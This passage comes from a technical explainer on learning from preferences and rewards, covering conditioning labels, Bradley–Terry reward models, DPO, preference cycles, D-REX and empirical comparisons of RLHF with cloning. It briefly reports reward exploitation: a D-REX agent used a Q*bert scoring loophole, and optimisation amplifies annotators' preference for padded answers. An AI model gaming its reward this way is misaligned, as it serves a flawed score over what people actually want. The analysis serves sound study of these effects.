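π(y | x, good) = p(y | x) P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

If A and B count as good, this gives A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, the same as imitating the filtered set. A model that learns perfectly therefore gains nothing from the extra examples. Any advantage has to come from what a real model learns by comparing responses labelled good and bad.

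Li, Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of label. The standard kind places each response in one of five score bands, and the developer requests the top band when using the model. Their own kind sets a minimum quality, so a response in the third band from the bottom serves as an example for the lowest three targets. They dropped targets below the median because nobody would request them, and in one version they wrote each target in plain words, such as a request for code with an efficiency score above 0.82.

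Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned to write efficient code and to reply politely to prompts that tend to provoke toxic language. The efficiency score compares a program's performance with that of reference solutions and is 0 if the program fails its tests. The toxicity score is the highest toxicity among five replies to a prompt, averaged across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Quark, an earlier conditioning method, generate and score new responses during training.

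| Training | Code efficiency | Code that passes | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the top quarter | 0.563 | 72.3% | 0.139 |
| Score bands | 0.650 | 71.8% | 0.134 |
| "At least" targets | 0.676 | 76.4% | 0.125 |
| "At least" targets in words | 0.714 | 77.7% | 0.115 |
| Quark | 0.730 | 81.3% | 0.107 |
| PPO | 0.719 | 82.6% | 0.102 |

Conditioning beat filtering on code efficiency and toxicity, and came close to PPO's efficiency score in about half the training time (12.4 hours versus 24.5). However, the dataset may have favoured conditioning because it already contained solutions ranging from slow to fast.

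With "at least" targets, good responses are repeated more often in training, which alone could have explained the improvement. Li, Dong and colleagues tested this by training a model on the same repeated responses without targets. It reached an efficiency of 0.598, well below the 0.676 with targets.

The subset-average result also applies to the new targets, at any fixed "at least" threshold. At the highest threshold, the training responses are the same as those in the top band, so an exact copy would have the same average quality. The proof doesn't rule out improvement on new prompts, which could happen if the model has learned from the whole series of targets how better responses differ from worse ones.

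Asking for scores slightly above the highest training target improved performance a little, but asking for still higher scores made it worse. When the researchers kept the weak targets they had otherwise dropped, toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.156, which is worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the top quarter.

### Labelling a robot's actions

A score for a whole response or attempt doesn't show which parts of it were good. A robot may fold a shirt successfully but waste a minute on one sleeve, or do everything well until it drops the shirt at the end. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes RECAP, a method that labels individual actions. The paper's policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

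The robot first attempts a task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict from the current situation how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than this network predicted. Suppose it predicts that 100 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts that 40 remain. The robot is 10 steps ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is +10.

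If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the training input includes the text "Advantage: positive"; otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive, on the assumption that the person intervened well. The policy trains on all the data by imitation and receives the positive label when it is used. In the exact case, this amounts to filtering the data action by action.

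Compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, the final policy more than doubled successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a simpler folding task, two rounds of learning from its own attempts, without any corrections, increased the robot's successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the starting policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

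New experience accounts for part of this, since the robot practised as well as receiving labels. But Amin and colleagues also compared ways of learning from the same data. On the simpler folding task, a version of PPO and a method that weighted actions by their advantage both had far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. The weighted policy succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. RECAP's conditioning also learns from low-advantage actions, which weighting largely ignores.

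Later tests have been less consistent. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tried labels like RECAP's on a robotic chess task and found they did no better than ordinary behavioural cloning. The policy still responded to the labels, succeeding 30% of the time with the positive one and 24% with the negative one. Adding the robot's successful attempts to the demonstrations beat cloning by about three points at two intermediate amounts of training, but not at the largest.

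*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) suggests that conditioning can disappoint because a simple conditioned policy chooses actions to match the advantage that the developer requests instead of always favouring better actions, so the request limits how much the policy can improve. The policy often falls short of the requested advantage, and sometimes the label has no effect and the policy imitates all the data alike. Such policies usually perform worse than dedicated reinforcement learning.

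The labels can also be wrong. In *SimPT* (2026), RECAP raised a score on simulated tasks from 66.6 to 76.5, but its value function judged the same attempts it had trained on, so it could partly memorise how they ended. This made its labels less reliable. *SimPT* refined the labels, and a real robot then plugged in a network cable in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 18 of 25 for standard RECAP.

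## How comparisons become a scalar reward

Filtering, weighting and conditioning all need someone to judge each response separately. Such judgements are hard to keep consistent, because one annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A *comparison* records a prompt, the response someone chose and the response they rejected. A reward model learns from many comparisons to give each response a single number, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. When the comparisons come from people, researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

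### Why ask people to compare?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't demonstrate. It is hard to show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip by controlling its joints, so the researchers compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips instead. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgements of written answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

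Comparisons also contain information that demonstrations lack. In the running example, the demonstrations can contain the same mix of A (correct and clear), B (correct but padded) and C (confidently wrong) whether readers want short answers or fuller ones. Comparisons show which kind readers want, because they usually choose A over B only if they want short answers.

A comparison can favour a response that is better than anything an annotator would write. Suppose the model occasionally produces an answer D that is clearer than A. An annotator who could never have written D may still prefer it. Cloning can't favour D unless somebody demonstrates it, but an annotator can compare D with A once the model has produced it a single time.

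### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators don't always choose the same response, so a reward model has to predict probabilities. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that y beats another response y′ is

P(y beats y′ | x) = exp R(x, y) / [exp R(x, y) + exp R(x, y′)] = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))

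where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

If the scores in the running example equal the true qualities of 1, 0.6 and 0, the formula gives these results.

| Pair | Difference in score | How often the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 0.6 | 65% |
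| A against C | 1.0 | 73% |

A reward model has to work backwards from the choices to the scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training minimises

L(R) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ(R(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − R(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

where yᵢ⁺ is the chosen response in comparison i and yᵢ⁻ is the rejected one. When annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, the average loss on that pair is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.67 if they differ by 0.4, and 0.93 if they differ by 2. The occasional choice of B is therefore useful, because it shows how large the difference should be. If everyone always chose A, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. People also slip now and then even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

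This is cross-entropy loss again, but the model now imitates the annotators' judgements instead of their writing. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the annotators' choice probabilities to the model's, averaged over the pairs in the data. They also show what the scores mean in a simple case. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻, the correct score is

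R(x, y) = log [p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x)]

A response that makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 60% of the rejected ones scores 0. One that makes up 10% of the chosen responses and 1% of the rejected ones scores ln 10, or about 2.3. A model that imitates only the chosen responses would prefer the first, because it is more common. This fits the weak rankings that Askell and colleagues got from imitation.

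Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of A, B and C leaves every probability in the table unchanged. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores so that they averaged zero. Even within a single prompt, if annotators compared A only with B, and C only with D, nothing in the data would relate the first pair to the second.

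The formula also contains the assumption that whichever response annotators choose more often is the better one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some such assumption about people is unavoidable.

### What a single number assumes

Scores put all responses in one order, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. But the majority preferences of a group of annotators may not form such an order, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose one ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

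The scores that best fit this cycle are all equal, so they predict a 50% chance for every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one favourite. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that language models' own choices can form cycles in the same way, by mixing several coherent orderings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single person's choices can also form a cycle if a different feature matters most in each comparison.

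Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, represent cycles by adding a second term to the difference in scores:

s(y, y′) = R(y) − R(y′) + vᵀWv′

Here v and v′ are vectors that the model computes for the two responses, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places. In two dimensions, the term can equal the sine of the angle from v to v′. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart on a circle and have equal scores, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 70% of the time. Adding this term raised one small model's accuracy by 1.23 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. The gain is small, so cycles probably explain few of the errors ordinary reward models make on that test.

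Differences between groups of users are a more serious problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on their comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms low-income students a great deal.

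For example, suppose 80% of users value other content at 0.6 and grant information at 0.5, while the remaining 20% value them at 0.1 and 1. Grant information has the higher average value, 0.60 against 0.50. But if everyone always chooses what they prefer, grant information loses 80% of comparisons and gets the lower score. If people instead chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, grant information would win 52% of the time, because the majority only slightly prefers the other content and would often choose grant information. Choices carry some information about how strongly people feel only when they are noisy.

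Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. Borda count is a voting rule that rewards tactical voting. An annotator who wants A to beat its closest rival, B, can lower B's score by claiming to prefer every other response to B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result of fitting one score to different people as a "mythical user". They measure the harm by comparing the average value that people get with the highest average that any single policy could give them. Let k be how reliably choices follow a person's own values, which lie between 0 and 1, so that someone chooses a response worth u over one worth v with probability σ(k(u − v)). If each person makes one comparison, no method can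 guarantee more than a fraction

(2/k) × (1 − e⁻ᵏ)/(1 + e⁻ᵏ)

of the best possible average. At k = 5 this is about 39%. *Nash learning*, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves this limit. RLHF's guarantee is at best about half as good when k is large, and can be far worse if the policy must also stay near a reference policy. These are worst cases, so ordinary populations may lose much less.

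Even a perfect method of this kind gives everyone the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy averages 0.5, but a policy that is given each user's type can average 1. They developed a method that learns from one comparison per user and adapts to groups known in advance, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have been 8% better than their method and 28% better than Nash learning.

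Adapting to groups of annotators is harder when nobody knows who belongs to which group. If A wins 60% of comparisons with B, every annotator may slightly prefer A, or 60% may always choose A and the other 40% always choose B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't reveal such hidden groups, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. A reward model should at least give similar scores to the two responses in a disputed pair, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the scores about as widely when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

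Another partial remedy, similar to REALM, is to learn how closely each annotator's choices follow the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a single value per annotator is too simple, since the same person may judge some kinds of prompt reliably and others badly.

### Maximising reward near a reference policy

Once the scores exist, training looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from a *reference policy*, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for staying close. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without a constraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. For a single prompt, the objective is

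J(π) = Σᵧ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the cost of moving away from it. This is the reverse divergence, which is practical here because the reference policy is itself a model, so a program can compute its probabilities.

The best policy follows from a short piece of algebra. Since R(y) = β log exp(R(y)/β), both terms fit into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σᵧ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

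Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled to add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

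Suppose the reward model has learned the true qualities. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are e² = 7.39 for A, e^1.2 = 3.32 for B and 1 for C. The table applies the formula to an exact copy of the original annotators and to a copy of the annotators who all pad.

| β | Original annotators: A / B / C | Quality | Everyone pads: A / B / C | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.68 | 20% / 70% / 10% | 0.62 |
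| 1 | 64.5% / 26.0% / 9.5% | 0.80 | 28.3% / 66.5% / 5.2% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 75.5% / 20.4% / 4.1% | 0.88 | 37.9% / 59.6% / 2.6% | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 92.3% / 7.5% / 0.2% | 0.97 | 67.7% / 32.1% / 0.2% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% / 1.1% / 0.0% | 1.00 | 94.0% / 6.0% / 0.0% | 0.98 |

With the original annotators, the policy at β = 0.5 already beats annotator 1, who averages 0.78. When everyone pads, lowering the sampling temperature only makes padding more common, but lowering β eventually makes A the most common answer. A overtakes B when

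0.2 exp(1/β) > 0.7 exp(0.6/β)

which requires β to be below 0.4/ln 3.5, or about 0.32. At higher values, the annotators' habit outweighs the reward.

In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the same trade-off by treating the demonstrations as a second reward. The RLHF policy then depends on the sum of the reward implied by the demonstrations and the reward learned from comparisons. In the padded example, the demonstrations favour B over A by β ln 3.5, which is 0.63 when β = 0.5, while the comparisons favour A by only 0.4. They point out that this sum ignores how much data supports each part, so a few unrepresentative comparisons can distort a policy learned from many demonstrations. They instead learn a single reward from both kinds of data together.

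A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, whatever the multiplier. If no annotator had written A and the copy never produced it, the best policy at any β would choose between B and C, and its quality could not exceed 0.6. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantees therefore require the reference policy to give every response some probability. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny one has nearly the same effect. If A started at one in a million and B at almost 100%, A would overtake B only when β fell below about 0.03. The model would also have to produce A during training for A to be rewarded. Comparisons can therefore identify a response that is better than any demonstration, but the model must already be able to generate it.

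The formula is exact, but Z is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to add up. So developers usually approximate π\* with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

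R(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π\* gives the loss for one comparison:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

The policy now acts as its own reward model. In the running example with β = 0.5, the best policy raises the probability of A from 50% to 75.5% and lowers that of B from 30% to 20.4%. The implied reward difference is 0.5 × [ln(75.5/50) − ln(20.4/30)] = 0.40, which predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, matching the actual rate.

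Each training step increases the log-probability of the chosen response and decreases that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on how wrong the policy's implied ranking is. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implied reward is zero and every comparison has the same weight. Pairs that the policy learns to rank correctly then count for less. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

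The DPO loss constrains only the responses that someone compared. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the reference policy produces three responses with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only comparison in the data prefers the first to the second. A policy that changes these probabilities to 20%, 0% and 80% has a loss of zero, even though the chosen response has become less likely and the response that nobody compared has gained the most. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response would have raised its probability to 100%. In experiments with small coding models, they saw the probability of the chosen programs fall during DPO, as Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect predicts. They propose a combined loss that starts out mostly as supervised fine-tuning and shifts towards DPO as the model grows more confident.

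### Scores without human comparisons

The formula for the best policy works with any source of scores. For code and mathematics, a program can often check an answer and give it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In the running example, A and B would both get 1, so as β approaches 0 the policy only approaches the demonstrations with C removed, which have a quality of 0.85. Yin and colleagues distinguish tasks where a test can confirm that a solution is as good as possible, such as writing code that works, from tasks where it can't, such as writing fast code. Someone may always find a faster program, but comparing two programs can still show which is faster.

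Another language model can also act as the judge. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with people's on summaries from two trained models. GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on the instructions, while people agreed with one another 65% of the time. Despite this similar agreement on individual pairs, the overall results could differ. People preferred the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time, while GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. With the first question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. An AI judge can thus introduce a shared bias of its own. Its choices can also form cycles. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of the cases it could test for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

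An older method, D-REX, produced rankings from demonstrations alone. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) first cloned a policy, then made it act at random in a growing share of steps. They assumed that more of this noise makes behaviour worse, so they ranked each recorded attempt, or trajectory, by how much noise they had added. They trained a reward model on these rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score.

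The D-REX experiments covered two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with one demonstration for each robot and ten for each game. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs, so there was room to improve on them. The table shows six of the nine tasks. The figures for the cloned policy and D-REX are from the best of three training runs.

| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX |
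|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Pong | 14.0 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. It scored 77% higher on Hopper and 418% higher on HalfCheetah. On Q\*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Across the other six Atari games, the average improvement was 39%, but that average includes a large gain on Beam Rider and a large loss on Pong.

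These results are consistent with the argument that demonstrations contain no ranking, because the ranking came from the assumption about noise. That assumption suits a robot, which falls over more often as its movements become more random. It would not help with the three annotators. Mixing random text into the copy's output makes A, B and C less frequent by the same proportion, so the ratio of appearances in less noisy output to appearances in noisier output is the same for all three. The reward model would learn that each of them is better than random text, but not that A is better than B.

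## What training on rewards gained and which faults it kept

If comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, a model trained on comparisons should be able to outperform the people it first imitated. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested this at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

### Better summaries than people had written

The researchers used 123,169 Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They fine-tuned language models on these summaries, then collected about 65,000 comparisons in which hired annotators chose the better of two summaries of a post. Finally, they applied RLHF to the fine-tuned models, using PPO.

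Annotators compared each model's summaries with ones that Reddit users had written. The supervised model had learned from summaries of this kind, so the comparison directly tests whether a model can outperform its demonstrators. Annotators preferred the summaries of a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, but preferred those of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. All the models sampled at temperature 0, so a low temperature alone was not enough for the supervised model to match its demonstrators.

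The reward-trained models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the reward-trained model's gain over the supervised one. After a correction for length, annotators still preferred the larger reward-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

The experiment also doesn't show that comparisons are more useful than demonstrations that cost the same. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid, closely supervised work, while the demonstrations were text that Reddit users had already posted. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a similar number of high-quality demonstrations, so some of the advantage may come from more careful annotators.

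Another of their measurements is harder to explain by the quality of the data. They used the supervised model's log-probabilities to predict which of two summaries annotators would prefer. When both summaries came from a reward-trained model, the predictions were right at most 50% of the time, and larger supervised models weren't reliably better. The reward models were right 62% of the time. This supports the argument that a cloned model's probabilities don't rank good responses by quality.

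### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to general requests when they trained InstructGPT in 2022. Annotators wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine model responses, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time.

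InstructGPT was trained on the comparisons as well as the demonstrations, so this result shows that adding comparisons helped, but not what the same effort spent on more demonstrations would have achieved. The annotators who judged the models had also supplied the training data, but a separate group who had supplied none of it preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as often.

The supervised stage of the project showed that a model's output can improve while its loss gets worse. The loss on unseen examples began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations, which is normally a reason to stop. But human ratings kept improving with further training, so the team trained for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose the final supervised model.

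*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot, reports that many of the researchers at first preferred written demonstrations, because each one contains more information than a comparison, and regarded reinforcement learning as unstable. They changed their minds because even skilled annotators varied a great deal in how well they wrote, and the fine-tuned model learned their worst answers along with their best. Reward training progressively removed the worst ones, as it does in the running example.

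*Llama 2* also describes the writing ability of the most skilled annotators as a limit on the fine-tuned model. A model that copies its annotators exactly will usually write worse than the best of them, though sampling at a low temperature can make a model write better than they do. The paper also attributes the success of reward training to people's ability to judge writing they couldn't have produced, which is a more persuasive explanation. But this is an interpretation of Meta's experience, and the paper doesn't test it in a controlled experiment.

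### What recent comparisons show

More recent work compares the two kinds of training mainly on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers. The title of an influential 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues states the paper's conclusion, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes".

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this holds in general. Chu and colleagues trained for relatively few passes through the data, another study used responses of uneven quality, and many studies used small or early models. Any of these choices could make supervised fine-tuning look worse for reasons unrelated to imitation. Li and Liu similarly object that such comparisons mean little unless they specify where the demonstrations came from.

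Many of the comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. The evidence that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities is fairly good. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after further reinforcement learning. According to a review of earlier work in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), supervised fine-tuning often damages general abilities, while reinforcement learning tends to preserve them. But the review adds that reinforcement learning can concentrate on a few successful strategies and make a model's behaviour less varied, and that most of these studies involve single responses instead of long tasks.

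Learning from its own outputs, rather than from the reward, may be part of what protects a model's old abilities. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method in which a model that can see a demonstration acts as the teacher, and a student model learns from the teacher's corrections to the student's attempts. This reduces forgetting without an explicit reward. The paper also discusses a comparison in which forward KL divergence fitted only the new data, while reverse KL fitted a mixture that included the model's old behaviour. Because the two objectives had different targets, the result doesn't show which forgets less when both have the same target.

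AI systems have solved long-open mathematical problems for which they had no demonstration to copy. But these results don't show what training on rewards contributed, because developers also use pretraining, demonstrations and a lot of computation. Measuring its contribution would require comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on rewards.

### Why a reward model helps when it learned from the same data

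Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) came close to that kind of control in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, though they compared two ways of learning from people's preferences, RLHF and DPO, rather than cloning and rewards. RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, usually works better than DPO, which doesn't. This is odd, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

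In an idealised case the two routes lead to the same place. Suppose that the possible reward models are exactly those of the form

R(x, y) = log π(y | x)

for some policy π that the language model can represent. Choosing the reward model that best predicts the comparisons is then the same as choosing a policy, π̂. As with the reward implied by supervised fine-tuning, maximising this reward plus entropy gives back π̂ itself, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that training directly on the comparisons would have found.

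To test whether real training behaves this way, Swamy and colleagues used Pythia language models and the Reddit summaries. They used the same loss, settings and comparisons for both routes. In the two-stage version, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the policy trained on the best and worst. The table, from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summaries to the human ones.

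| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Two-stage training, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage training, starting from DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Most of the improvement over SFT came from using comparisons at all, and the reward model added another 5 to 10 points. A second pass of DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the reward model's advantage. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found evidence that none of them fully accounts for it.

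| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| New responses provide new information | The reward model that ranks them learned only from the original comparisons |
| DPO fails to stay near the reference policy | Both routes used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| New responses make the policy easier to optimise | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Two-stage training still improved on DPO when every response in the comparisons came from one model |
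| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which is itself unexplained |

They favour a sixth explanation, that checking is often easier than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, a reward model can learn the rule for judging from fewer comparisons than it would take to teach the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

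This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when checking is as hard as generating. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two such tests. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which take little planning. They won 21.9% of comparisons after DPO and 23.2% after a further round with a reward model. In the second, summaries were scored by their overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see. A reward model would need to know the hidden summary to score this way, and a model that knew it could write it out. The extra round didn't improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after.

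The explanation has passed tests that could have refuted it. But the experiments cover only one kind of task and fairly small models, and two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. The researchers never directly measured the complexity of a reward or a policy. Their best indirect evidence is that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model did.

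### When cloning leaves out what rewards need

Reward training usually starts from a cloned policy and can't strengthen a response that this policy never gives. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy cloned from few demonstrations can leave out an action needed for good performance.

Take the annotators who all pad, and who give the clear answer A 20% of the time. With five demonstrations for a prompt, the chance that none of them is A is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Suppose that four are B and one is C. If a response appears k times among n demonstrations, and there are K possible responses, then

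cloned policy: k / n

posterior policy: (k + 1) / (n + K)

The posterior policy allows for uncertainty about what the demonstrators would have done next. It averages all the policies they might have had, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrations, assuming every policy was equally plausible beforehand. The cloned policy gives A a probability of 0, and the posterior policy gives it 12.5%. Reward training with the true qualities and β = 0.2 then raises the cloned policy's quality only to 0.59, because it can't produce A, while the posterior policy reaches 0.83. As n grows, the two formulas converge.

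Wagenmaker and colleagues add noise where the data leaves the right action uncertain. They train many predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations, measure how much the predictors disagree in each situation, and add a corresponding amount of noise to the demonstrated actions before cloning them. Adding random actions everywhere would also restore A, but it would make the policy worse in situations where the demonstrations are plentiful and clear.

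The test covered 16 simulated kitchen tasks. After cloning, the robot attempted each task many times, and a second network learned from the successes and failures to choose the best of several actions the policy proposed. The table shows average success rates.

| Cloning method | Before learning from rewards | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
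| Equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Noise where the data is uncertain | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The policies were about equally good before the robot learned from rewards, so a test at that stage would not have revealed the problem. On another set of tasks the gains were usually smaller, and one was only 2 points. A real robot was trained on ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. Its successes rose from 3 to 5 out of 20 with ordinary cloning, and from 7 to 13 out of 20 with the new method.

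A further test on a simple lifting task showed that the variety helped by giving the second network better actions to choose from. Success reached 83% when the ordinary policy gathered the experience and the more varied one then proposed the actions, but only 29% when the two policies swapped roles.

Whether this would help language models is an open question. The formula itself would be useless for whole responses because it would give probability to every possible string of text, and nearly all of those are gibberish. Language models' broad pretraining may also already cover many answers that the annotators never wrote.

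### How optimisation amplifies annotators' biases

Annotators who compare responses have biases, just as annotators who write them do. Training on rewards can make a model greatly exaggerate a mild preference among annotators, whereas cloning only reproduces a habit they share.

Suppose readers want short answers, so the true qualities of A, B and C are still 1, 0.6 and 0. But annotators working quickly are impressed by length and choose the padded answer B over A 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices could score A at 0.6, B at 1 and C at 0. The table shows what happens when training starts from a copy of the original three annotators.

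| β | A / B / C | Average score from the reward model | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 47% / 42% / 10% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 41% / 54% / 5% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 18% / 81% / 0% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 3% / 97% / 0% | 0.99 | 0.61 |

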